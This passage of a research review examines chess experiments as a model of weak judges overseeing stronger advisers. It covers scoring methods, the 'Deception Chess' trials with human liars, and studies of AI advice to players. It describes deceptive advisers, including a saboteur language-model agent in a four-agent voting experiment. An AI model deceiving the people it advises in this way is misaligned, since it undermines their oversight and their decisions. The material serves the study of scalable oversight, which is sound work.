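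The overall results would give little sign that the reference engine had missed some flaws. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are flawed, and a judge rejects 60% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. If the engine misses 20 of the flaws, the experimenter counts 80 flawed recommendations and 920 sound ones. If the judge is equally good at spotting the flaws the engine catches and the ones it misses, the measured detection rate is still 60%, and the measured false-alarm rate rises only from 20% to 20.9%. If the judge instead accepts all 20 recommendations whose flaws the engine missed, but still rejects 60% of the other 80, the measured detection rate remains 60% while the true rate is 48%.

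Using a different engine helps only if it makes different mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that their attack also worked against other superhuman Go engines without further training. Although amateurs can beat the attacker, it won a small share of games (2.5%) against Tseng and colleagues' transformer at 512 visits, again without having trained against it.

Playing the position out has the same limitation. If two copies of KataGo finish the game, the attacking side may never try to capture the ring, because it also evaluates the ring as safe. The result will then appear to confirm the score. Debate between two copies of one engine could fail in the same way, since neither copy would find the refutation.

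An experimenter can still rely on positions that an exact solver or a tablebase covers, and on the kinds that people already know how to judge. Playouts against an attacker trained to exploit the engine can expose some further errors. None of these checks identifies a shared blind spot that nobody has discovered. For advice outside the exactly solved positions, the detection rate is therefore the share of *known* flaws that the judge rejects.

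### Equal scores and unequal difficulty

A correct score can still be a poor guide to how people's games will turn out from that position. Park compared the results of human games from the 1,661 "equal" positions with the results that the players' ratings predicted. The typical position favoured one side by about two percentage points of expected score. In 71 positions, the same side was favoured by at least five points in both of two groups that shared no player accounts, and in four of those positions the skew was at least ten points. The pattern recurred eight months later, including among accounts absent from the first set of games.

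In the strongly skewed positions, players on the disadvantaged side also took 67% longer over their move than players on the favoured side. Park couldn't tell whether the positions caused the skew, because people who choose a particular opening may be unusually good at it. The skew is also small compared with the damage from a serious flaw. It matters most when two pieces of advice have nearly equal scores, because it can then make the lower-scored one better for a human player.

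Barthelemy measures a line's difficulty in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of a player's chance of finding the whole line. A line of eight half-moves scores between 0, when every move is obvious, and 8, when every move is a coin toss between the best two. The eight-half-move line in the earlier example scores about 0.1 bits for his model expert and 5.5 for his model beginner. He treats 4 bits as manageable. About 64% of positions in his sample of games were within 100 centipawns of equal, and in that range even experts often faced lines above 4 bits.

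### Choosing flaws that look sound

If a planted flaw gives away the queen, nearly every judge will reject it, and the experiment will reveal little. Maia, the set of networks that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained on human games, can help find subtler flaws. The reference engine first lists the moves that substantially worsen the player's position. The Maia network for the judge's rating then estimates how often players at that level choose each one. A bad move that 20% of those players would make is a much better test than one that only 0.5% would make.

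Maia can also help separate judges by skill. A bad move that tempts players rated 1100 but not those rated 1900 should fool judges at the lower rating more often. If both groups detect it equally well, they may be using something other than chess knowledge, such as the adviser's tone. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether a player, or a large share of players, would blunder in a given position. An experimenter could use it to find positions where blunders are likely before choosing the moves.

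However, Maia predicts the moves people make on their own, not the advice they accept. A judge may accept a strange move because the adviser explains it well. Sound advice from a strong engine can also look strange, so the experimenter should match sound and flawed moves on how natural they look. Otherwise a judge could score well by rejecting every unfamiliar move, and would then reject the best advice from a much stronger adviser.

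### From centipawns to the chance of winning

To weigh good advice against bad, an experimenter needs to know how much each changes the result. Centipawns are a poor unit for this because the same centipawn loss matters more in a close game. On the Lichess formula given earlier, a drop from 0 to −100 centipawns reduces the winning chance from 50% to 41%, while a drop from +600 to +500 reduces it only from 90% to 86%. In the earlier example, where the best move scored +0.40 and the adviser's −1.10, following the advice lowers the winning chance by 13.7 percentage points.

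Other formulas for converting scores to winning chances, such as Stockfish's own curve, give different results. According to Park, Lichess fitted its formula to games between players rated about 2300. *Chess AI* pairs a Leela score of −4.67 pawns with a winning chance of 5.9%, where the Lichess formula would give 15%. The raw scores of two engines may also follow different conventions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) notes that Leela gives its most extreme values only to forced results, so differences between its scores are not directly comparable with differences between Stockfish's.

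The choice of unit also determines what counts as a blunder. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) define centipawn loss as the fall in the engine's score after a move, limited to between 0 and 1,000. As a rough guide, they call losses of 50 to 100 noticeable mistakes and losses well above 100 blunders. *LLM CHESS* (2025) uses Lichess's thresholds, under which an inaccuracy lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, a mistake by at least 20 and a blunder by at least 30. From a level position, these thresholds equal losses of about 110, 230 and 377 centipawns. A move that loses 200 centipawns from a level position could therefore be a blunder in the first study but only an inaccuracy in the second.

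Averages of raw scores can be misleading too. *DeliChess* (2026), a study of groups discussing chess puzzles, found that the engine's score improved in 174 of 321 cases and worsened in 97. Yet the average change was a loss of 0.94 pawns, with a 95% confidence interval from −14.8 to +12.9, because a few positions had enormous scores. The study therefore used bounded measures such as expected score, which lies between 0 and 1.

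When weaker players will finish the game, the experimenter can use their results to fit a new conversion from engine scores to expected results. Keren did this for copies of Stockfish set to a 1500 rating, fitting the engine's forecasts at each move number to the actual results. The corrected forecasts worked much better for identifying when outside help would be most useful.

Keren's experiments also show why the timing of a single intervention matters. Under a simpler rule than the one described earlier, the helper stepped in as soon as it expected its move to raise the forecast by at least 0.205. With one such move, White averaged 0.656, compared with 0.705 under the rule that also accounted for the value of waiting. The immediate change in score therefore only partly measures what a move is worth to a weak player.

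If an experimenter picks positions at random, the advice will hardly matter in most of them. Picking only critical positions avoids this, but then the judge knows that something is at stake, which players in a real game aren't told. Mixing random and critical positions would show whether the judge becomes careful at the right moments.

### Scoring the judge

A judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate depend on two things: how well the judge tells flawed advice from sound, and how suspicious the judge is in general. A statistic called d-prime separates them:

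d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The measure assumes that each recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the judge rejects it when the suspicion passes a cutoff. Sound and flawed advice produce two overlapping bell curves of suspicion, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell sound advice from flawed advice. The measure also assumes that both curves have the same width, so a study should report the two rates alongside d′.

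Take a judge who rejects 60% of flawed and 20% of sound advice. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is about 1.1. Suppose that 60% of the advice is sound, that following sound advice adds 0.10 to the chance of winning, and that following flawed advice costs 0.30. A judge who followed everything would change the chance of winning by

0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.30 = −0.06

per decision. The judge in the example accepts 80% of sound advice and 40% of flawed advice, which gives

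0.6 × 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.

Ignoring the adviser would give the same result. The advice this judge accepts is sound 75% of the time, which is exactly the trust threshold for these stakes.

A more suspicious judge with the same d′ would do better:

| Share of flawed advice rejected | Share of sound advice rejected | Gain from sound advice | Loss from flawed advice | Net change per decision |
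|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.060 | 0.120 | −0.060 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.036 | 0.024 | +0.012 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.060 | 0 | +0.060 |

A judge with a d′ of 1.1 who uses the best possible cutoff rejects about 88% of flawed advice and 53% of sound advice, and gains only 0.014 per decision. A judge may therefore be able to recognise bad advice and still gain almost nothing from a strong adviser. Training should aim to improve whichever is holding the judge back, discrimination or the cutoff.

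Small experiments measure these rates imprecisely. With 50 flawed recommendations, an observed detection rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 70%.

A judge with a high success rate on single decisions can also do poorly over a whole plan. If a plan contains ten planted flaws and the judge has a 0.9 chance of catching each, the chance of catching them all is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To have a 95% chance of catching all ten, the judge would need a 0.995 chance of catching each. These figures assume that catching one flaw doesn't affect the chance of catching another. If the flaws are all of one kind, the judge may catch all of them or none, and the chance of catching all ten could be as high as 90%.

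Catching a single flaw may be enough if the judge then dismisses the adviser. A judge who detects each flaw 60% of the time has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing all of ten independent flaws. But if the judge also wrongly flags 20% of sound recommendations, the same rule would dismiss an honest adviser within ten recommendations 89% of the time.

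## Trials in which some advisers lied

Volunteers on the forum LessWrong soon tried the experiment Yudkowsky had suggested. They completed two full games, and one volunteer wrote two debates about single positions. Few people took part, and the records are mostly the players' own accounts, so the trials are best read as case reports.

### A win for a judge who trusted a liar

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reported the first game on 3 November 2023, two and a half weeks after the suggestion. The judge, Alex, played at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and his three advisers at about 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest adviser, and Aphyer and Adam Yedidia were the liars. Someone outside the game assigned these roles at random and told the advisers privately. Alex and his advisers talked in one chat, where Alex posted a screenshot after each move.

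The opponent was Komodo 12, a bot on the site Chess.com with an official rating of 1600. Zane thought this was inflated and put the bot at 1200 to 1300. Ideally, the opponent would always have beaten Alex and lost to the advisers, but Alex and the advisers were too close in strength for that. Even a bot halfway between them, 350 rating points from each, would score on average about one point in every eight games against an adviser.

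The liars gave good advice at first. On move 17, Adam suggested a pawn advance that turned out to be Alex's first big mistake, and hardly anyone objected. Zane had considered two of Black's replies but missed the one Komodo chose.

On move 21, Alex had to choose between an active queen move to d5 and a quieter one to d3. Zane and Adam favoured d5. Aphyer also believed d5 was best, so tried to talk Alex out of it by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped there and saying the move was probably a plot by Zane. Alex chose d3. Engine analysis after the game showed that d3 was the best move and that Black really could have trapped the queen on d5. By Aphyer's own account, the main effect of the sabotage was to save Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

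The episode is hard to score because Alex followed advice that was meant to deceive him, but that advice was sound by the reference evaluation, and the honest adviser's recommendation was flawed. Alex said he knew that someone was deceiving him, so he avoided positions that looked risky, whoever recommended them.

Komodo then gave away material, and Alex won, using about two and a half of the three hours allowed. By then Adam had admitted lying, so Alex had to decide whether Zane or Aphyer was the honest adviser. He was 70% sure it was Aphyer. Adam, who knew only his own role, was 90% sure it was Zane.

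If Zane's estimates are right, a player of Alex's strength would score only 0.05 to 0.15 per game against this bot without help. The win suggests that the advice was useful, and Alex said he could tell he was making better moves than usual. But one game is weak evidence, and Komodo played worse than the advisers expected. Aphyer had planned to be honest for almost the whole game and betray Alex late, and thought 15 more moves would probably have been enough to do so.

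Suspicion also reduced the honest adviser's influence. On move 30, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler winning position, and the others distrusted the idea because it was a sacrifice. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should hold back good moves that look suspicious. A reader proposed that the adviser name the best move, admit that it looks bad and offer a safer alternative.

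Adam had the opposite difficulty. He kept recommending a king move that everyone disliked, because he thought an honest adviser would not give way to players who were probably lying.

### A loss for a judge who identified the liars

Max Thibodeaux, who was new to chess, was the judge in the second game. Conor Bekaert advised him honestly, while Blake Young and Henri Lemoine lied. All three advisers had Chess.com ratings of roughly 1900. Zane chose a weaker bot, Komodo 10, whose official rating of 1400 was again somewhat inflated. The time limit was three hours, as before.

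Max didn't know chess notation well. His second move probably resulted from a misunderstanding with his advisers, and on move 15 he moved the wrong pawn. Two moves later, Conor strongly advised him to exchange queens, but he followed Blake and Henri instead.

Max made the decisive mistake on move 22, when Blake told him to take a rook in the corner with his knight. Conor insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but the group felt short of time and Max took the rook at once. White captured his queen in reply and checkmated him on move 34.

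After the game, Max was sure that Blake had been lying. He had thought there was only one liar, but when Zane told him there were two, he picked Henri as the second with 90% confidence, and he was right about both.

Alex won while trusting the wrong adviser, and Max lost although he could name both liars. Liars often give good advice and honest advisers make mistakes, so spotting a liar is a different skill from spotting a bad move. A judge who knows who is lying still has to know what to do when the honest adviser is wrong. Judging each move on its merits may work well even for a judge who can't tell the advisers apart.

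Two details make this contrast less clear, though. Max named Blake only after the game, so losing his queen may have convinced him. His mistake about the rules may also have misled him earlier. If only one of the three advisers had been lying, any two who agreed would have included an honest one, so siding with Blake and Henri against Conor on move 17 would have been reasonable.

Zane found it worrying that the liars did better when the gap in skill was wider. With a novice, the advisers could discuss only a move or two ahead. Beyond that, they had to rely on general strategic ideas, and Conor found it harder to use these to show why his suggestions were better. One reader concluded that debate would not work as a safety technique once the gap was too large, because both sides can appeal to general principles and the judge can't see which principle matters in the position. The two games can't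 establish this, because the advisers, the opponent, the liars' tactics and the judge's understanding of the rules also differed between them.

### Two written debates

In a full game, a judge learns about the advisers from how their earlier suggestions turned out. Debates about single positions remove that help and are much quicker to run. In *AI debate*, Willis wrote two such debates for LessWrong readers and played all four advisers. The debates were meant for players rated below about 1700 on Chess.com.

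In the open debate, readers could question both advisers before choosing White's move. The honest adviser, C, wanted to advance a pawn one square, to h3, while the liar, D, wanted to advance it two squares, to h4. A reader who estimated their own rating at about 1450 questioned both and chose D's move, with 75% confidence that D was trustworthy. The reader expected that more time would raise this confidence to about 85%.

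The engine scored C's move at about +2 and D's at −2. By the Lichess formula, playing D's move instead of C's cuts White's winning chance from 68% to 32%, more than enough to count as a blunder.

D's case depended on the claim that if Black answered by capturing a pawn on g4, White could win material with a series of checks. This was true, but Black would still be winning. The reader had prepared traps to catch the liar, but they all concerned a different reply by Black, and the reader never asked C about the capture. Even with an engine's help afterwards, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning after six more moves by each side.

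At one point the reader had pretended to reject both advisers and asked them to compare two other moves. In reply, C mentioned almost the same series of checks and added that Black would be slightly better afterward, despite having lost material. The reader didn't connect this clue with D's claim.

Under Willis's rules, each adviser answered only the reader's questions and never responded to the other adviser, so the open debate was more like two consultancies side by side. Willis thought a direct question to C would have exposed the disagreement, though the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe. A white knight was also missing from the board until a reader noticed.

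The fixed debate allowed no questions. Adviser A, who was honest, wanted Black to move the queen to c5, and adviser B, who was lying, wanted to exchange queens. Each made a case, criticised the other's and replied to the criticism. Of the five readers who gave a preference, three, with ratings of 2100 (US Chess Federation), 1900 (Chess.com) and about 1450, chose the liar's move. A fourth, rated about 1400, leaned towards the honest adviser in both debates because the liars had ignored some of the opponent's obvious replies. The fifth also chose the honest adviser's move, but partly because it looked less human and so more like an engine's choice.

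The 2100-rated player's choice of the liar's move does not show that a liar can fool a player that strong. The move still left Black with the better position, and Willis admitted that the two moves were too close in value for a good test. The player was also stronger than Willis and found the exchange of queens natural, so they may well have chosen it without any advice. Only the 1450-rated reader reported settling on a move before reading the arguments.

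That choice was a move neither adviser had suggested. After checking with an engine, the reader thought both advisers' moves were probably better. If so, following the liar still improved the reader's play, which a detection rate alone would not show.

### Losing track of the line

In the fixed debate, adviser A answered one objection with a line of 19 half-moves. The 1900-rated reader couldn't picture the line and doubted that it mattered, since both players had so many other options along the way. The 1450-rated reader sided with A at first but couldn't check for hidden traps in lines three or more moves deep. A's analysis then began to look deceptive, and the reader switched to B. By then the reader was too tired to examine B's argument as closely, and later suspected that B might have seemed just as untrustworthy if examined first.

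That reader had also noticed a strong continuation that A never mentioned because Willis had overlooked it. The omission counted against the honest side, since an honest adviser's oversight can look like a lie to a weaker judge. Something similar happened in the first game, when Zane missed Black's reply on move 17.

Willis kept the arguments short to avoid a wall of text, so they left out moves that readers immediately thought of. Longer arguments could have covered those moves, but readers would have lost track sooner. General principles were easier to follow, but the lying adviser could cite them just as well. Willis concluded that two advisers could not settle a disagreement by arguing over tactical lines, because there are too many possible continuations. Irving and colleagues address this problem by playing one line to the end of the game, which neither of Willis's debates did.

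### Whether confusion and haste spoil the second game

Zane listed confusion over notation and the shortage of time as confounders. One reader replied that both were part of the problem being studied, because people who take advice from AI systems about alignment will also make elementary mistakes and run out of time, so part of an adviser's job is to anticipate this. Another reader objected that a novice who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. This reader compared it to giving a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never written code. The first reader answered that people today may understand the alignment of superintelligent systems about as well as the grandmother understands programming.

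The first reader also thought that honest advisers would stop for a few minutes to teach the notation. If fear of being deceived prevented this, that would also be a finding. In fact, Conor and Zane had both explained some of the notation during the game. Zane accepted that the time limit was part of the design, but thought that people facing the real problem would at least be clear about their goal.

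A game with three honest advisers would largely settle whether lying caused Max's defeat. If he lost just as badly with them, the defeat would mainly show how hard it is to advise a novice. The effect of time pressure needs a separate test. Both games averaged about four minutes a move, and the second ended with most of an hour unused, so Max's fear of running out of time may have done more harm than the limit itself.

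Another reader wanted several games of 20 to 30 minutes instead of one long one. Zane replied that advisers need time to write and the judge needs time to compare what they wrote.

### Whether judging is easier than finding moves

Alex found it much easier to judge the suggested moves than to think of good ones himself. The advisers often proposed moves that he recognised as good but would not have considered. OpenAI's alignment plan at the time assumed that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and Alex thought the game gave no reason to reject that assumption. He doubted, however, that his result would hold for a larger capability gap.

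Much of the advice Alex received was good because the liars were still building trust, and good moves are easier to recognise when most of the suggested moves are good. He also accepted the bad pawn advance on move 17. In Willis's open debate, the reader felt fairly sure of a wrong judgment. So a judge's sense that evaluation is easy needs to be checked against the answer key, preferably over many positions where the proportions of good and bad advice are known.

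### Whether advisers should use engines

Zane did not want the advisers to use engines, because the judge was meant to assess an adviser's reasoning, and a person who passes on an engine's move can only guess at the reasons for it. A volunteer replied that a player working with an engine can still explain most moves, even if some explanations are wrong, and that the much larger skill gap between adviser and judge would better model advice from a superintelligent system.

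It is unclear whether engines would help the liars or the honest adviser more. A liar could set deeper traps, but the honest adviser could find the refutations. One reader expected the honest side to gain more, because ordinary engines look for good moves, not persuasive bad ones, and contradictions are easier to find in invented details. Giving engines only to the liars would probably make their task easy. One suggested compromise was to let each adviser consult an engine three times per game, so that a liar could save one consultation for the critical moment.

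Participants also argued about whether the advisers could play out their disagreements. Zane ruled out test games because nobody can try a real alignment plan somewhere else first. But one participant pointed out that two advisers who discuss moves and counter-moves are already playing out part of the game, and it is hard to say where argument ends and a test game begins. The proposed fix was to limit each adviser to one recommendation and one answer to a question from the judge, but this would also take away the honest adviser's best way to expose a false claim.

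### Missing controls

The volunteer who wanted some games with three honest advisers also wanted the judge to play the opponent alone before and after the trial, in case the judge improved. Neither report includes results from either kind of game, so readers can't tell how much the advice helped, or separate the harm done by lies from the harm done by conflicting advice, misunderstandings and suspicion.

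If the judge loses to a stronger opponent, the loss is weak evidence of deception because the judge would probably have lost anyway. A reader therefore suggested also using an opponent weaker than the judge, since a loss would then be much stronger evidence of deception.

Two games are far too few in any case. Suppose a judge wins half the games with honest advisers and 30% when two of them lie. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 90 games of each kind. At two and a half hours a game, four people would have to be present for 450 hours of play. Single positions take far less time, so Willis's format is promising despite the poor choice of position in the fixed debate.

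### Later versions

Zane planned a series of isolated puzzles with anonymous advisers, but later wrote that the project never got past two games. In January 2024, Chris Land, the titled player who had described how a liar can leave out the best move, posted another design, also called "Deception Chess". The players would discuss only the quality of particular moves and then compare their views with a hidden best answer. Some rounds might have no liars, which would supply one of the missing controls. Land warned that most human advice looks deceptive when the opponent is reasonably strong, even if the adviser means well. No results from either design appear to have been published.

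Zane has since suggested automating the whole game, with language models in every role and chess engines of various strengths to help them. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with a weaker judge and two lying advisers. In the experiment by Le Mercier and colleagues, four agents choose by vote, and at most one is a saboteur. The agents are equally capable, so the experiment can't show what happens across a capability gap. It does have the controls that the human trials lacked, with 20 games per condition from the same 20 openings.

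The table gives the engine's median score at the end of the game, in centipawns, from the agents' side. The warning told every agent that one of them might be a saboteur.

| Who chose the moves | No warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0 | not tested |
| Four honest agents | +198 | +46.5 |
| Three honest agents and a weak but honest one | +91 | +64 |
| Three honest agents and an early version of the saboteur | −116 | +72 |
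| Three honest agents and a stronger saboteur | −284.5 | +145 |

Replacing one good agent with a weak but honest one made the result 107 centipawns worse, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing it with the early version of the saboteur made the result 314 centipawns worse, so deception did more damage than incompetence. The warning helped when there was a saboteur but did harm when there wasn't, because honest agents began to accuse one another and sometimes themselves. If the medians are treated as averages, the warning is worth giving only when the chance of a saboteur exceeds about 45% for the early version or 26% for the stronger one.

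Alex and Max both knew from the start that someone was lying, so some of the trouble in their games may have come from suspicion alone. The agents' results can't show how much, since people may react differently to such a warning. Surprisingly, the table shows that the warned agents did better with the stronger saboteur than with no saboteur. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that suspicious agents cooperate better when they can agree on whom to blame, but with 20 games per condition, part of the difference may be luck.

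## Controlled experiments with honest advisers of unequal quality

The two deception games had one judge each and no controls. Other researchers have run much larger randomized experiments, with up to about 300 participants, in which chess players receive advice. The advisers in these experiments never lie and give bad advice only because they are weak, so the results show how judges treat advice when nobody is trying to deceive them.

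### Tournament players and two advisers

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) ran the experiment closest to the judge-and-adviser design, reported in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*. They recruited 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon in the summer of 2023. Nearly half had no official rating, and the rest had an average rating of 1490.

Each player evaluated 20 positions from past games by choosing the engine's score from four options: 2.4 or 0.7 pawns in White's favour, or the same in Black's. In each of two rounds, players had eight minutes to evaluate ten positions, then saw one adviser's answers and had four minutes to revise their own. The experimenters picked one of each player's 40 initial and revised answers at random and paid $10 in vouchers if it was right.

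One adviser was an International Master rated 2335, higher than any participant, who was right on 75% of the positions. The other was a casual player with no rating, who was right on only 15%, which is worse than guessing. Every player received advice from both, one in each round. The experimenters told 54 players which adviser they had and told the other 48 only that the two were equally likely. Both advisers were human and neither gave reasons, so players could judge the advice only by their own view of the position and, if they had been told which adviser they had, by the adviser's strength.

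Bouacida and colleagues then split the players by rating into a stronger and a weaker half. The master's advice raised the share of right answers from 41.2% to 50.8% in the stronger half and from 32.9% to 42.5% in the weaker half, a gain of 9.6 percentage points in both. With the casual player's advice, the share fell from 42.4% to 38.4% in the stronger half and from 29.4% to 26.1% in the weaker half, but drops of that size could be due to chance.

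The players would have scored much higher if each had followed whoever was right more often, themselves or the adviser. In the rounds with the master's advice, this would have added another 22.0 points to the stronger half's score and another 30.0 to the weaker half's, bringing both to about 73%. The stronger players therefore achieved about 30% of the available gain and the weaker players about 24%. Bouacida and colleagues had not planned this comparison, because they had not expected players to ignore so much advice. It also sets a high standard, since the players knew at most the master's rating and never his accuracy.

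A perfect judge, who recognised the right answer whenever either they or the master had found it, would have scored about 84% in the stronger half and 81% in the weaker, only about ten points more than the simple rule gives. When an adviser is honest and much stronger, most of the benefit comes from following the advice, so the experiment measures willingness to defer more than skill at spotting errors.

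### How often players kept their own answers

The table covers only cases where the player's first answer differed from the adviser's. In the remaining cases, the player switched to a third answer.

| What the player knew about the adviser | Weaker half: kept own answer | Weaker half: took the adviser's | Stronger half: kept own answer | Stronger half: took the adviser's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 2335 | 46.8% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 42.5% |
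| Unrated casual player | 78.8% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 9.5% |
| Equally likely to be either | 64.3% | 27.3% | 79.7% | 15.3% |

Players mostly ignored the casual player's advice, as they should have, but they also kept about half of their own answers when they knew that a master disagreed. They probably understood the difference in strength, since tournament players know what ratings mean. Bouacida and colleagues suggest that players were overconfident, liked to stay in control, or had become attached to answers they had just worked out, but a questionnaire about the desire for control did not predict who kept their answers. Time pressure may also have mattered, because players had four minutes for ten positions, or 24 seconds for each.

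Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they did not know who the adviser was. Players kept their own answers 1.9 percentage points less often when the adviser was a master than when the adviser was a casual player, after adjustment for the position, the player's rating and the size of the player's first error. The standard error was 3.4 points, so the difference could easily be zero. Knowing who the adviser was widened the difference by another 16.8 points.

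Comparing acceptance rates for the two advisers is an insensitive test of judgment, because the master was sometimes wrong and the casual player sometimes right. If a judge accepted right answers 20 points more often than wrong ones, the master's acceptance rate would exceed the casual player's by only 12 points. Given this margin of error, players may have had a modest ability that the experiment did not detect. They also had little to inspect, because an answer such as "+0.7" does not show what the adviser saw, whereas a judge can try out a recommended move on the board.

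Even so, the players were too sceptical of the unidentified adviser. The two advisers were right 45% of the time on average, slightly more often than the stronger half of players managed alone and much more often than the weaker half. A typical player in either half would have done better by copying every answer the adviser gave.

### The best move or only a warning

An adviser can also help without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official chess titles, play full games. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments (what the researchers call an action signal). In others, it only marked the moment as critical (an attention signal). In the rest, the players had no help.

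*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the researchers' article in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that both signals led to better results than no help. Showing players the best move improved that decision more, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer over their moves. A warning improved the immediate decision less, but it also led to stronger play on later moves. Warnings gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move. Novices benefited less from warnings.

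The article doesn't say how large the decline after direct advice was. Players who received best moves still did better than players without help, so the decline offset only part of the benefit. The researchers think the advice interrupted players' thinking. Players moved quickly when the tool gave them the answer, and one admitted to getting lazy and trusting the signals without calculating. The decline may also have occurred because an engine's best move often leads to a position the player doesn't understand.

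The tool's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether players would have rejected a bad tip. It does suggest that a test made up only of critical positions will overstate the detection rate, because a judge who knows that every position is critical is in effect alerted to pay attention each time.

### What explanations do

Bouacida's advisers gave no reasons for their advice. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) tested whether reasons help, using 60 online participants who knew the rules of chess but were not experts. Each participant played nine endgames a day for three consecutive days. White could win each endgame in fewer than five moves with best play, and Stockfish defended. Participants received help in the middle three games of each day, and the other six showed how well they played without it.

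Das and Chernova assigned each participant to one of four kinds of help:

- no help
- a highlight on the best move
- the highlight with a reason drawn from Stockfish's evaluation, such as a threat to the king
- the highlight with reasons that could also mention an immediate capture, a check or a forthcoming checkmate

Only the group given the fullest reasons, which added chess knowledge to the engine's evaluation, won significantly more of the unaided games than the group with no help. It also won more than the group that saw only highlights, although its average move was not significantly better than theirs. Neither highlights alone nor reasons taken only from the engine's evaluation produced a significant improvement. The two groups given reasons did not differ significantly from each other, so it is uncertain how much the added chess knowledge contributed.

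The method split Stockfish's evaluation into named terms, such as king safety, and put the most important ones into words. Stockfish's developers have since removed those terms, and its neural network has no equivalent list. An explanation of a current engine's move therefore has to come from another source, and it is less certain to give the real reason for the move.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared real explanations with empty ones. Online participants practised puzzles involving two tactics: the fork, in which one piece attacks two others, and the pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. After a wrong move, a program recommended the right one. One group received no explanation, and another received an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third group was told what the move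 did, for example that a pawn would attack the king and a rook at once.

All three groups then solved new puzzles without help. The score rewarded both speed and few attempts:

| Explanation during practice | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Real | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, participants given real explanations did significantly better than those given empty ones, but not significantly better than those given none. During practice, the group with empty explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none, but its score then fell the most when the help stopped. Shymanski and colleagues obtained these results after excluding 163 of 371 test attempts because participants had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes.

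In the survey, the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or the program, and if anything the group without explanations was the most satisfied. These results don't support the abstract's claim that most explanations will increase users' satisfaction regardless of quality. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred each time one appeared. Participants also rated the empty explanations about as highly as the real ones for explanatory power, so beginners could learn from a good explanation without recognising that it was better than an empty one.

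Das and Chernova's participants judged their own progress more accurately. The group given the fullest reasons improved the most and, from the second day on, also rated its own improvement highest.

Neither experiment asked anyone to accept or reject a move, and the recommended moves were good in both. The experiments show that informative reasons can help beginners play better afterwards, but not whether they help beginners judge the advice itself. To test judgment, an experiment would need to attach real, empty and false explanations to both sound and flawed moves. If real explanations made judges accept more sound and flawed moves alike, they would raise trust without improving d′, the measure of how well judges tell the two apart.

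### Whether judges can be taught

If explanations can teach beginners, a strong engine might also teach strong players to recognise good moves they would normally reject. Schut and colleagues tried this with four grandmasters in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), later published in *PNAS*. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that seemed to guide its choices, kept those that another network could learn from examples, and chose puzzles to illustrate them. The grandmasters attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

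The study had no control group, so practice with this type of puzzle, or chance, may explain some of the improvement. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's preferred move, so a grandmaster who became better at predicting AlphaZero would score higher even in positions where AlphaZero was wrong. This kind of teaching could help a judge accept strange but sound moves, but it could also pass on the engine's blind spots.

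How people receive help during training seems to affect how much they learn. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, which Poulidis also worked on, describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. The training program alerted all of them to critical positions and, if they missed the best move, showed it to them afterwards. One group could also press a button to see the best move before playing. The learning gain was 64% for students without the button and 30% for those with it. Students with the button asked for help more often as the weeks went on and played fewer training games, although they recognised the risk of relying on it too much.

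Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* analysed data on 52,000 players from an online chess platform. Feedback on failures improved later play and feedback on successes made it worse, but players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success. People training judges might therefore get better results by choosing the examples themselves than by letting the judges choose.

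Practice with an engine that rarely errs may also weaken a judge's most important skill, spotting errors. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (2023) reports that players with access to chess computers were less successful at exploiting human opponents' blunders. The proposed explanation is that engines don't make careless human mistakes, so players who train with engines see fewer blunders. A judge who practises only on sound advice could have the same problem, and training with planted flaws might prevent it. However, none of these studies measured whether training improves a judge's detection rate.

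### Advice that a weaker player can follow up

All these experiments treat the engine's best move as the best advice. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, instead looked for the move that gives a particular player the best expected result, given how that player is likely to continue. If the player gets only one tip in a game, the value of recommending move *a* in position *s* is

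gain(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*).

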